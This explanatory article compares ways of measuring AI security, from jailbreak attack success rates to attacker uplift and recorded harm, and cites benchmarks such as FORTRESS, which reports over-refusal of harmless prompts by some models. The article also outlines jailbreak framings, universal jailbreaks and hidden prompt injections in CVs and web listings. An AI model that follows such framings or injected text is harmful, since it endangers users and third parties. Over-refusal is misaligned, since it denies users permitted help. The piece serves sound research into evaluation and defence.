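# Measuring AI security by harmful outputs or by real-world consequences

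## What is measured between a prompt and a harm

AI security is the study of how people attack AI systems, or use them to attack others, and of how to stop them. Much of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers set rules on what their models may produce, and researchers test the models by trying to make them break those rules. They usually report the percentage of attempts in which the model produced something its rules forbid.

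A forbidden answer from a model leads to harm, such as a theft or a poisoning, only after several further steps, any of which can fail. Critics of the usual measure, the percentage of forbidden answers, therefore want researchers to report something closer to real injury: what an attacker gains from the model, what damage an attack does to a working system, or what harm people have suffered. The choice of measure matters because different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

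### Jailbreaks, injections and safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. In one well-known case, a user asks the chatbot to play a late grandmother who used to recite a forbidden recipe at bedtime. The user still wants the recipe and has changed only the framing of the request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, assigns the recipe to a hazard category and the grandmother framing to an attack category. An attacker can use the same framing for any hazard.

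In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve it. According to the post, this works because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from everything it has received, including the CV. OpenAI compares the technique to phishing, with the model in place of the person the email fools.

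The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap, and people mix them up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (getting past the model's own safety training) and an injection by how it works (overriding instructions that the model should trust). Hidden text that makes a translation tool write computer code is an injection, though it may break no safety rule. The grandmother story, typed into a bare model with no other instructions to override, is only a jailbreak. Usage is far from settled. The programmer Simon Willison, who covers the subject on his blog, Willison (2026), objected when the US standards agency NIST classified jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection.

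A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a scam, the model may refuse, as its developer trained it to. If the user rephrases the request, a classifier (a separate program that checks requests and answers) may block the exchange, and after enough tries the developer may suspend the account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these measures, along with identity checks and cash rewards for people who report jailbreaks. Developers combine such measures so that the failure of one does less damage, a strategy the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

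How well a safeguard works depends on whom it has to stop. A threat model is a description of the attacker and their means, target and goal. Maple and colleagues assume an attacker who sends a single text message and has no access to the model's internals. Clymer and colleagues assume a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A model that withstands a single message may well fail against someone who keeps trying for two weeks.

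### How the field came to count outputs

The habit of counting began before chatbots, when researchers who attacked machine learning systems worked largely on programs that label images. An attacker altered a picture slightly so that the program mislabeled it. Scoring was easy because each picture had a correct label.

In July 2023 a research team claimed that it could automatically generate an effectively unlimited number of text strings that make chatbots answer forbidden questions. With so many attacks available, it was natural to report a success rate. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini, who researches such attacks, compared defending chatbots with defending image models, in remarks that Willison reproduces. He said that the image problem had one very simple objective, yet the community had made very limited progress on it after ten years and more than 9,000 papers. Chatbots reminded him of that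 work. An attacker has countless ways to get an answer to a question that the model first refused, and he thought that preventing this was the harder problem.

When research moved from images to chatbots, refusal replaced the correct label as the desired output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most jailbreak studies take safety to mean refusing to comply with harmful prompts. The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful, though studies differ in what they treat as one attempt. The judge can be a person, another model, or a program that searches the response for set phrases. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, used to produce mostly descriptions of those faults. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, it now increasingly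 produces rates, which people use to claim that one system is safer than another.

Refusal is a poorer standard than an image label. The abstract of the ICML workshop talk *How (not) to hack AI?* notes that chatbot outputs touch on complex social matters and that developers have been moving away from judgemental refusals. A test that still counts every non-refusal as a successful attack will then report a high attack success rate for a model that is doing what its developer intended.

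The benchmark by Maple and colleagues is a fairly careful output count. They gave eight models 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, first as written and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Because the unmodified prompts already produced more than half the unsafe-answer rate of the jailbroken ones, they report the difference between the two conditions as well as the rate under attack. Their judges assess whether a response legitimises or enables harm, so the score takes some account of usefulness, but they judge this from the text alone, and nobody in the study tried to use the answers.

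### The chain from attempt to harm

A prompt leads to an injury only if someone attempts misuse, the safeguard fails, and the answer is good enough to use. The attacker must then complete the act, which may take money, materials and skill that no chatbot supplies, and the act must hurt someone. Attributing the injury to the model also requires showing that it would not have happened anyway.

| Link in the chain | What one would have to know | Measure taken at this link |
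|---|---|---|
| Attempt | How many people try, and how often | None of the four; a test sets this number itself |
| Safeguard fails | Whether the model gives a forbidden answer | Harmful outputs (ASR) |
| Answer is usable | Whether the answer would work if someone followed it | Attacker's gain |
| Act completed | Whether the attacker finishes the job | Attacker's gain; damage to a working system |
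| Someone is hurt | Who is worse off, and by how much | Recorded harm |
| Would not have happened anyway | What the attacker would have managed without the model | Attacker's gain; the other measures need a separate estimate |

To measure an attacker's gain, researchers can give people a task with and without the model and compare how far they get. To measure damage to a working system, they connect a model to something like a mailbox or a code repository, attack it, and check what changed. To measure recorded harm, they use reports of past events. Measuring at an early step between prompt and harm requires assuming that the later steps would follow. Measuring recorded harm requires fewer assumptions, but it is possible only after the harm has happened and somebody has noticed the model's part in it.

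In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) define risk as the product of three terms: how often someone starts a sequence of events, the probability that the entire sequence occurs, and the size of the resulting harm. They note that data on harm directly linked to AI systems is scarce, so they ask experts to estimate the terms.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on cyber attacks, splits frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and states the result as annual economic damage. It models nine kinds of attack. Human experts supplied the estimates for one of them, and language models playing experts supplied the rest. In seven of the nine, the estimated risk was higher when attackers had current AI than when they had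 little or none. More attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success per attempt and larger losses per attack all contributed to the increase.

These are judgements rather than observed losses, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. If the broad pattern is right, though, an attack success rate helps estimate the odds that one attempt gets past one barrier, which is only a small part of what changes when attackers get hold of a model.

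### Two invented models

The following invented numbers show how a model with a lower ASR can lead to more harm. Models A and B each face 1,000 attempts by people who want help with a harmful act. A's safeguards fail on 20% of attempts, but A is not very capable, so only 5% of the answers that get through are usable. B's safeguards fail on 5% of attempts, but B is more capable, and 60% of the answers that get through are usable. For both models, 10% of the people with a usable answer complete the act, and each completed act counts as one harm.

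| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Forbidden answers | 200 | 50 |
| Usable answers | 10 | 30 |
| Completed acts (harms) | 1 | 3 |

Model B's ASR is a quarter of model A's, but it leads to three times as many harms because its share of usable answers is twelve times as high. The number of harms is N × f × u × c, where N is the number of attempts, f the ASR, u the usable share and c the share of people with a usable answer who complete the act. Ranking models by f gives the right order only if u and c differ between them by less than f does.

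That condition is easiest to meet when comparing versions of the same model. If B's developer improves the safeguards and the ASR falls from 5% to 1%, expected harms fall from 3 to 0.6, provided that the answers still getting through are no more usable than before and that people do not respond by trying more often. Comparing a small model with a large one is less reliable. Maple and colleagues found that jailbreaks raised the unsafe-answer rate of the smaller models in their panel by about 21 percentage points on average, far more than for the panel as a whole, though they call the result preliminary because it covers only three small models. If larger models also tend to give more competent answers, the invented case may not be far-fetched, but the study cannot confirm this because it did not test whether the answers work. Maple and colleagues also recommend reading safety scores alongside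 capability scores, because a system that does nothing is trivially safe.

The last link in the example is whether the attackers would have succeeded without the model. If model A's one successful attacker would have found the same instructions with a search engine, A added no harm. If two of B's three successful attackers would also have managed without it, B added one successful attack. If all three would have managed, neither model added any harm, even though B gave out thirty usable answers and A only ten.

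The harm a model adds can even be negative. Model A gave 190 forbidden answers that were useless, and someone who trusted one of them may have failed where a textbook would have worked. It is therefore safer to compare total harm with and without the model than to go through the model's own cases one by one. Clymer and colleagues do this by estimating the existing level of risk, then the risk once the safeguarded model is on the market, and taking the difference. Their calculation is based mainly on time. If a novice spends longer getting around the safeguards than the answers would save, the novice is no better off, even though the jailbreak worked.

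### When the victim is the user

The invented example covers only misuse, where the user is the attacker and someone else is hurt. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a study of attacks that make models write insecure code, says that in jailbreaking it is often unclear who the victim is. In the attack it studies, the attacker is a third party, and the victims are clearly the programmer who asked for the code and anyone who later uses it.

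Many prompt injections follow this second pattern. In an example from OpenAI, someone asks a model to research a holiday, and a comment on one of the listings contains hidden instructions. The traveller has done nothing wrong but could be harmed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mailbox. According to the paper, an injection may let the attacker divert the agent from its task, extract data, or make it take unauthorised actions.

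The chain is shorter in such cases because the system itself carries out the harmful act, with whatever access its user has given it, so whether its answer is usable rarely matters. David C describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker the system's tools directly. An injection that works one time in a hundred on an agent with access to a bank account could therefore matter more than a jailbreak that works half the time on a chatbot that can only produce text. Some harm to users involves no third party. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues includes suicide and self-harm among its eleven hazards, and the person who elicits such an answer from a model may be the one it endangers.

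With agents, counting forbidden answers can also miss unsafe behaviour. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak defences in an agent set-up and examined the intermediate steps as well as the final response. In some cases the defence filtered the final response, but the agent's planning, memory or tool use remained unsafe. A judge who read only the final response would have scored those attacks as unsuccessful.

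## The case for counting harmful outputs

People who count harmful outputs mostly accept that an output does not by itself injure anyone. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long pathway to a biological attack. It is "really hard to test the end-to-end risk", she says, so her team and others rely on snapshots of how someone could use AI along the way.

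A count of harmful outputs measures how well a model's safeguards work at the time of testing. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models for security flaws, argues for this measure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not whether they are good. An attacker refused by one model can also try another, so safety depends on the capable models with the weakest safeguards. "To compare safeguards fairly, you need a shared yardstick," FAR.AI writes. Harmful outputs can provide one because a tester can send the same requests to every model and compare the replies.

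### From a list of requests to a rate

Researchers start with a list of requests that a model should refuse. They use an attack to rewrite each request, for example by setting it in a story, and send the rewritten requests to the model. A judge then marks each response as harmful or harmless, and the attack success rate is the share marked harmful.

AdvBench, an early list of about 500 harmful instructions, came from the team that automated the writing of jailbreak strings in 2023. The team used a program to search each response for stock refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a success. In 2024, HarmBench tested 18 attacks against 33 models and defences on 510 harmful behaviours, and introduced a classifier trained to judge the responses. JailbreakBench, from the same year, has 100 harmful requests. It adds 100 harmless requests on matching themes and a public archive of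 attack prompts, so that other teams can repeat a test.

Searching outputs for refusal phrases has become less reliable as developers have moved away from flat refusals. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, gives an example in the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Someone who asks an OpenAI model how to build explosives may get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture, which a phrase search records as a successful attack.

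A plain count of harmful answers also gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard that the data company Scale AI retired in January 2025, had this weakness because it ranked models only by the number of violations in their responses to 1,000 human-written prompts. *FORTRESS* (2025), the paper behind a later Scale AI benchmark, sets safeguards the harder goal of keeping dangerous knowledge from hostile users without making the model less useful.

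To test both halves of that aim, experienced red teamers wrote adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and each has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime is paired with a request for the history of that crime. According to Scale AI's results page, *Fortress*, each adversarial prompt has four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains actionable information. Three language models answer them, and the majority decides. The risk score is the average share of questions answered yes. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

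Among an older group of models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 12.96, but it refused 21.07% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 had a risk score of 16.01 and refused 7.42%. Scale AI gives both models the top rank on risk, so a buyer who looked only at that rank would miss that Claude refused harmless prompts almost three times as often. At the other extreme, DeepSeek R1 had a risk score of 74.39 and refused hardly any harmless prompts.

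The MLCommons benchmark measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* calls this difference the "Resilience Gap". The same automated judge scores the model with and without the attack, so the gap cannot come from a change of judge. In version 0.5, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade.

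The unsafe rates given earlier imply a gap of about 7.6 points in version 1.0, which Maple and colleagues ran on eight models. This is not evidence of progress, because the two versions covered different sets of models, and MLCommons had planned a more accurate judge and a wider range of attacks for the second. The gap is also hard to interpret without the baseline, because a model that answers every forbidden request without any attack has a gap of zero.

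### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking, counts attacks instead of answers. It defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, Davies explains that such attacks matter more than a single toxic remark because a harmful project can take many exchanges with a model, and a universal jailbreak works in all of them.

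The test used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose openly, and the other half are technical questions with no stated purpose. Outside specialists checked whether someone could reword the technical questions into something innocent. They partly disagreed on chemistry and explosives, since much of that knowledge also has industrial uses.

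Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, that can be combined into hundreds of millions of possible attacks. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red teamer chose another 500 by judgement. To save money, they first tried every attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of those were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on the full 72.

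A response counted as harmful only if three automated checks found that it complied with the request, was relevant to what the attacker wanted, and contained enough of the harmful points on a list prepared for that request. A safety lecture would therefore not count as a successful attack.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
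|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, not an amount anyone spent. After 1,000 random attacks have failed, a working one may still exist, but it is probably rare, and finding it by random search would probably cost at least that much. All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

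The counts are probably too low, perhaps by a lot. Staff at FAR.AI labelled 600 responses by hand and compared their labels with the automated judge's. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. If the misses fell evenly on all attacks, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be scored at about 69% and fall below the threshold. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, even an attack that worked on every request would fall below it.

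The misses cannot be quite that even, because the same judge found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not affect the comparison between models. That is plausible for the overall ranking, where one side has hundreds of universal jailbreaks and the other has none. It is less certain for individual results, such as the finding that the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

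### Testing early and often

Counting harmful outputs is practical because a developer can do it before release, when a model has not yet had the chance to harm the public. OpenAI relied on offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing when it described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can run such tests too. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts through the developers' ordinary programming interfaces, without special access to the models.

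Because the tests are cheap, testers can also repeat them as models change. F5 Labs, the research arm of F5, a company that sells security products, publishes its own security index. In August 2026 Grok 4.5 had the lowest score on the index, 45.20, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. This fits FAR.AI's finding that random search turned up more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3, though the two groups use different tests and their scores are not directly comparable. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* now ranks Grok 4.7 third, at 93.31. If the index is roughly right, one developer's safeguards got much worse and then much better within a few releases. Injury statistics probably wouldn't show such rapid changes.

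Output tests also measure something the developer controls. A poisoning depends on the poisoner and the supply of materials as well as the model, whereas a forbidden answer is a failure of the safeguard, which the developer can try to repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it.

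The pattern of failures can show where a model's safeguards are weak. Grok and Gemini held up well on biology questions but much worse on chemical, nuclear and explosives questions. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast took this to suggest that their developers knew how to harden a model but had not done so in the other areas. Gleave partly agreed. According to the podcast's account, he said that voluntary commitments had focused on biology and that safeguards take about a year to mature. He added that harmful requests are easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where more of the knowledge has legitimate uses.

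Evidence in Davies's talk suggests that more capable models are not reliably safer, so safety needs a separate test. Scores on capability benchmarks were only weakly related to resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Testers broke every system, but for some models the time they needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The summary of the talk attributes this increase to engineering effort, not to greater intelligence.

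### Assuming a capable attacker

Security researchers usually assume a competent attacker who will look for the weakest point, rather than waiting to see whether anyone exploits a flaw. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, trace this habit to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Research on image models showed the need for this assumption. Later studies broke more than 50 published defences with attacks tailored to each one, and many of those defences had looked strong only because the original tests were weak.

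On this view, one working attack is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, whoever found it. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, since a better attacker might have succeeded. The universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's table therefore show that the safeguards on Grok and Gemini can fail, while the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show only that 1,500 fixed attacks did not work well enough to count.

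Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they describe as more expensive and particularly effective against the most robust models. They present their test as a minimum standard, and Gleave said in the podcast that a determined expert could still break Anthropic's and OpenAI's models within weeks. A test that omits the strongest known attacks falls well short of the tradition that Schwinn and colleagues describe, but it is a reasonable way to catch models that fail against ordinary attacks.

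### The plea for measurable objectives

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to choose goals that they can measure reliably. In earlier work on image models, they explain, the question had an exact form: how far can an attacker move the model's output, given a limit on how much they may change the input? Written out, the quantity is

δ\*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), taken over all permitted changes x̃ of the input x,

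where f is the model and d measures the distance between two outputs. Any actual attack gives a lower bound on δ\*, because the worst case is at least as bad as what the attacker achieved. A mathematical proof of robustness gives an upper bound. The true value lies between the two, and better attacks or better proofs narrow the range.

Researchers have no agreed way to define d for a chatbot. Two answers can share most of their words, yet one can be far more dangerous than the other. People also disagree about which answers are harmful, so researchers use a language model as a judge, and its mistakes affect their results. Schwinn and colleagues add that the developer of a proprietary judge may change it between studies, and that overall scores mix different kinds of harm. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even for models whose developers never trained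 them to avoid it.

They suggest narrower tests, such as checking whether an attack makes a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Researchers could also train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a hidden trigger, and test whether an attack extracts the key. The key is harmless, but everyone can agree on whether the attack extracted it.

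Schwinn and colleagues' argument therefore only partly supports the benchmarks described above. It supports counting outputs but not, or not always, counting *harmful* outputs, and these benchmarks all depend on a judge of harmfulness. A defender of the benchmarks can still argue that if researchers struggle to agree on whether a paragraph is harmful, they will hardly find it easier to agree on how much that paragraph contributed to a real poisoning.

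Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simple tests may come to differ from real threats, which is the main objection to their proposal. Attackers face whole systems, with filters and account monitoring around the model. People working by hand also found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time, a weakness that automated attacks had missed. Schwinn and colleagues therefore propose using simple tests alongside realistic ones.

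### When the output is the harm

Some outputs cause harm with almost no further steps. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. A person shown in such an image is harmed once it is online, and the user needs no materials or skill to cause that harm.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, sorted them with the help of an AI tool, and applied the resulting proportions to the full set. *The New York Times* looked at about 4.4 million images from nine days, counted only sexualised images of women, and made a more cautious estimate of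 at least 1.8 million.

Both estimates count the outputs of a product in use rather than those of a laboratory test, and both are far more informative than a count of unused recipes would be. But they do not count victims. The campaign group included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the users' prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist. One person may also appear in many images. To count the people Grok's users had harmed, researchers would have to identify who was in the pictures.

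The case shows that how directly an output leads to harm depends on the type of content. A developer has good reason to treat every sexual image of a real person, and any sexual image of a child, as serious. The same argument does not apply to a set of instructions.

### What the count puts first

A developer trying to improve these scores will deal first with attacks that are easy to find and that unlock harmful outputs across a whole domain. If the benchmark also scores over-refusal, the developer cannot improve the scores simply by blocking everyone. These are sensible priorities for the part of the system the test covers.

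The test by Timm and colleagues covers a fairly small part of the problem. They tested models through direct chat requests, not as agents with tools, and left out models that anyone can download. They also did not measure how many people attempt misuse, whether the harmful answers were accurate, or how much an attacker would gain from them. They expect that checking the answers' accuracy and usefulness would change the ranking little, citing recent research in which jailbreaks no longer made capable models less competent. They plan to add capability tests in later editions.

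A count of jailbreaks also does not show how urgent any one of them is. When FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks that it considered severe, one developer said the problem was not on its roadmap. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that another developer, shown the same kind of output, treated it as a top priority.

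## The case for measuring what an attacker gains

A preprint from June 2023 describes an exercise in which students at MIT asked a chatbot about dangerous pathogens. The chatbot suggested four that might cause a pandemic and gave instructions for making them. Policymakers and journalists took notice, and an output test would have recorded a clear safeguard failure. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that the exercise did not test whether the chatbot was more helpful than Google. They think it premature to draw conclusions about biological risk from the exercise, and say that later studies which did make the comparison had less clear-cut results.

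On this view, a harmful answer matters only to the extent that it helps an attacker do more than they already could. Researchers should therefore measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the best other tools available.

### Uplift as a difference

Written out, uplift is

U = E(R with the model) − E(R with the baseline)

R is the result the researchers score, such as whether the attacker finishes a task or how good their plan is. E is the expected value, the average over many attempts, which is used because a single attacker may be lucky. The baseline is the set of tools the attacker would have without the model. Both terms must describe the same kind of attacker with the same task and amount of time, or the difference will reflect something besides the model. If 10% of novices finish a task with web search and 40% finish with web search and the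 model, the uplift is 30 percentage points.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide the two numbers instead of subtracting them, which gives a ratio of 4 here. They prefer a ratio because laypeople can understand it and because it has no unit, so researchers can compare different tasks. If nobody can do the task without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny.

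A ratio can mislead about the amount of harm, though. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1% is tenfold and a rise from 30% to 60% is only twofold, but among 1,000 attackers the first adds 9 successes and the second adds 300. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures for this reason. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would add far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Ratios of quality scores also depend on where the scale starts. Scores of 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 become 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the ratio drops from 2 to 1.5 although the attackers did the same work. The difference is better for estimating harm, but an infinite ratio (a rise from zero) is still worth reporting.

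### How the baseline decides the answer

In an invented example, a jailbroken new model gives novices correct instructions for a harmful task, and 40% of those novices complete it.

| What the novice would otherwise use | Share who would finish | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 38 points |
| Web search | 10% | 30 points |
| Web search and an older model | 25% | 15 points |
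| Web search and a downloadable model without safeguards | 40% | 0 points |

The model's answer is the same in every row. It quadruples the number of novices who finish compared with web search, so it is a serious failure by that baseline. But it adds nothing over the downloadable model, which novices would use instead if the answer were blocked.

Almost all attackers have some tools, so comparing a model's help with having no tools exaggerates the gain. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues want the comparison group to have search engines and other common resources. The right baseline also depends on the threat. Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing the model with human experts if the fear is that it will attack computers on its own, and with existing programs that search for software flaws if the fear is that it will find such flaws.

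The zero in the table also rests on assumptions about how attackers behave. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives three conditions that would have to hold for a rival's unsafe model to make a developer's own safeguards pointless. Attackers would have to know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. The brief rates the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely. If only half the novices in the example knew about the downloadable model and the rest relied on web search, the baseline would be 25% and the uplift 15 points.

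### A trial with people in it

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring uplift directly through an experiment with three conditions. The same task is done by people with ordinary tools and no AI, by the model alone, and by people using the model through the interface that real users would have. The uplift is the difference between people's results with and without the model. Comparing the model's results alone with those of people using it shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its work. If the model does as well alone, an attacker's lack of skill offers little protection.

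Unlike most behavioural researchers, Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm, because a missed danger would do more harm. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They also don't accept a statistically insignificant result as evidence of safety. Researchers who claim that a model is safe should have to show that its uplift lies within limits they set in advance.

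Their example of an effect that would matter is a fivefold gain. That would be a poor threshold for tasks people can often manage already. If 30% of people succeed with web search, even a model that made everyone succeed would increase the success rate only 3.3-fold.

Existing trials are a long way from this standard. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Four do not report how many people took part, and only one released its data.

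### Marginal risk and the defences already in place

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to society as a whole. They use "marginal risk" to mean the danger added by open models, which anyone can download and modify. Their framework has six steps. An analyst first describes the attackers and their method, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then assesses what risk open models add, judges how easily people could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

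Because the framework includes defences, marginal risk can be low even when uplift is high. A model may help a novice write far more convincing phishing emails, but if spam filters still catch them, few more people will lose money.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They add that these studies do not by themselves show an increase in risk, though they are not necessarily wrong.

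Their two analyses reached opposite conclusions about marginal risk. They judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but an open model can be adapted to a particular person, needs little expertise and may run on a phone. The judgment about software flaws was based on the models of early 2024 and assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools, so it should not be applied to the models of 2026.

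### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry fit these measures into a sequence of three questions about a system X and a malicious use Y. The first is plausibility, or whether X can do Y even once. The second is performance, or how well X does Y, including how reliably and cheaply, and whether it improves on other methods. The third is observed use, or whether people use X for Y, who they are, and how often they do it.

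Most jailbreak tests provide evidence of plausibility. Even for plausibility, a negative result is uncertain, because a better prompt or an added tool may bring out an ability that testers missed. Uplift is a question of performance, and the conclusion can change depending on which result researchers choose to score.

Goldstein and Sastry describe a field experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators. People wrote some of the letters and a language model wrote the others. Legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often, so the model's uplift was slightly negative when measured by replies per letter. But a propagandist who wants to fake public opinion could use the model to produce thousands of such letters at little cost, and a trial that ignored cost would miss most of that gain.

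Observing how people use a technology can show that researchers tested for the wrong thing. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption source code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. That did not happen, but criminals used encryption to hide their activities. Even a careful measurement of how much the code helped Soviet spies would not have revealed the criminal use.

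### When every developer points to the others

Once a dangerous model is on the market, the next one adds less to what attackers can already do. In the invented example, a developer willing to accept 20 points of uplift could approve the older model, which adds 15 points over web search alone. Another developer with the same limit could then approve the downloadable model, which adds 15 more. The new model would also pass, because it adds nothing. Each release would meet the limit, but the share of novices who finish would have risen from 10% to 40%.

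*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six companies whose safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

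When several developers are dangerous at once, each can also add little to the total risk even though that total is large. In a discussion of the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant imagines three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2%, and removing any one developer lowers it only to 96%, so each could truthfully claim to add about three percentage points.

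One reply is to fix the baseline at a past date, such as the technology of 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly accepts comparisons with standard tools such as internet searches, but not with every other available model, since some of those are already unsafe. A fixed baseline shows how much AI has added in total, while a current one shows what withholding this model would prevent. Both are worth knowing, and a developer can report both. In the example, the figures would be 30 points against the fixed baseline and zero against the current one.

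Reporting both deals with the measurement problem but does not settle who is responsible. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five operators liable.

### Trials that cannot reach the end

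Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that a large trial can take months, while new models appear much faster. A trial also cannot include the harmful act itself. Goldstein and Sastry note that researchers would have to give a new model to a real propaganda agency to learn how the agency would use it.

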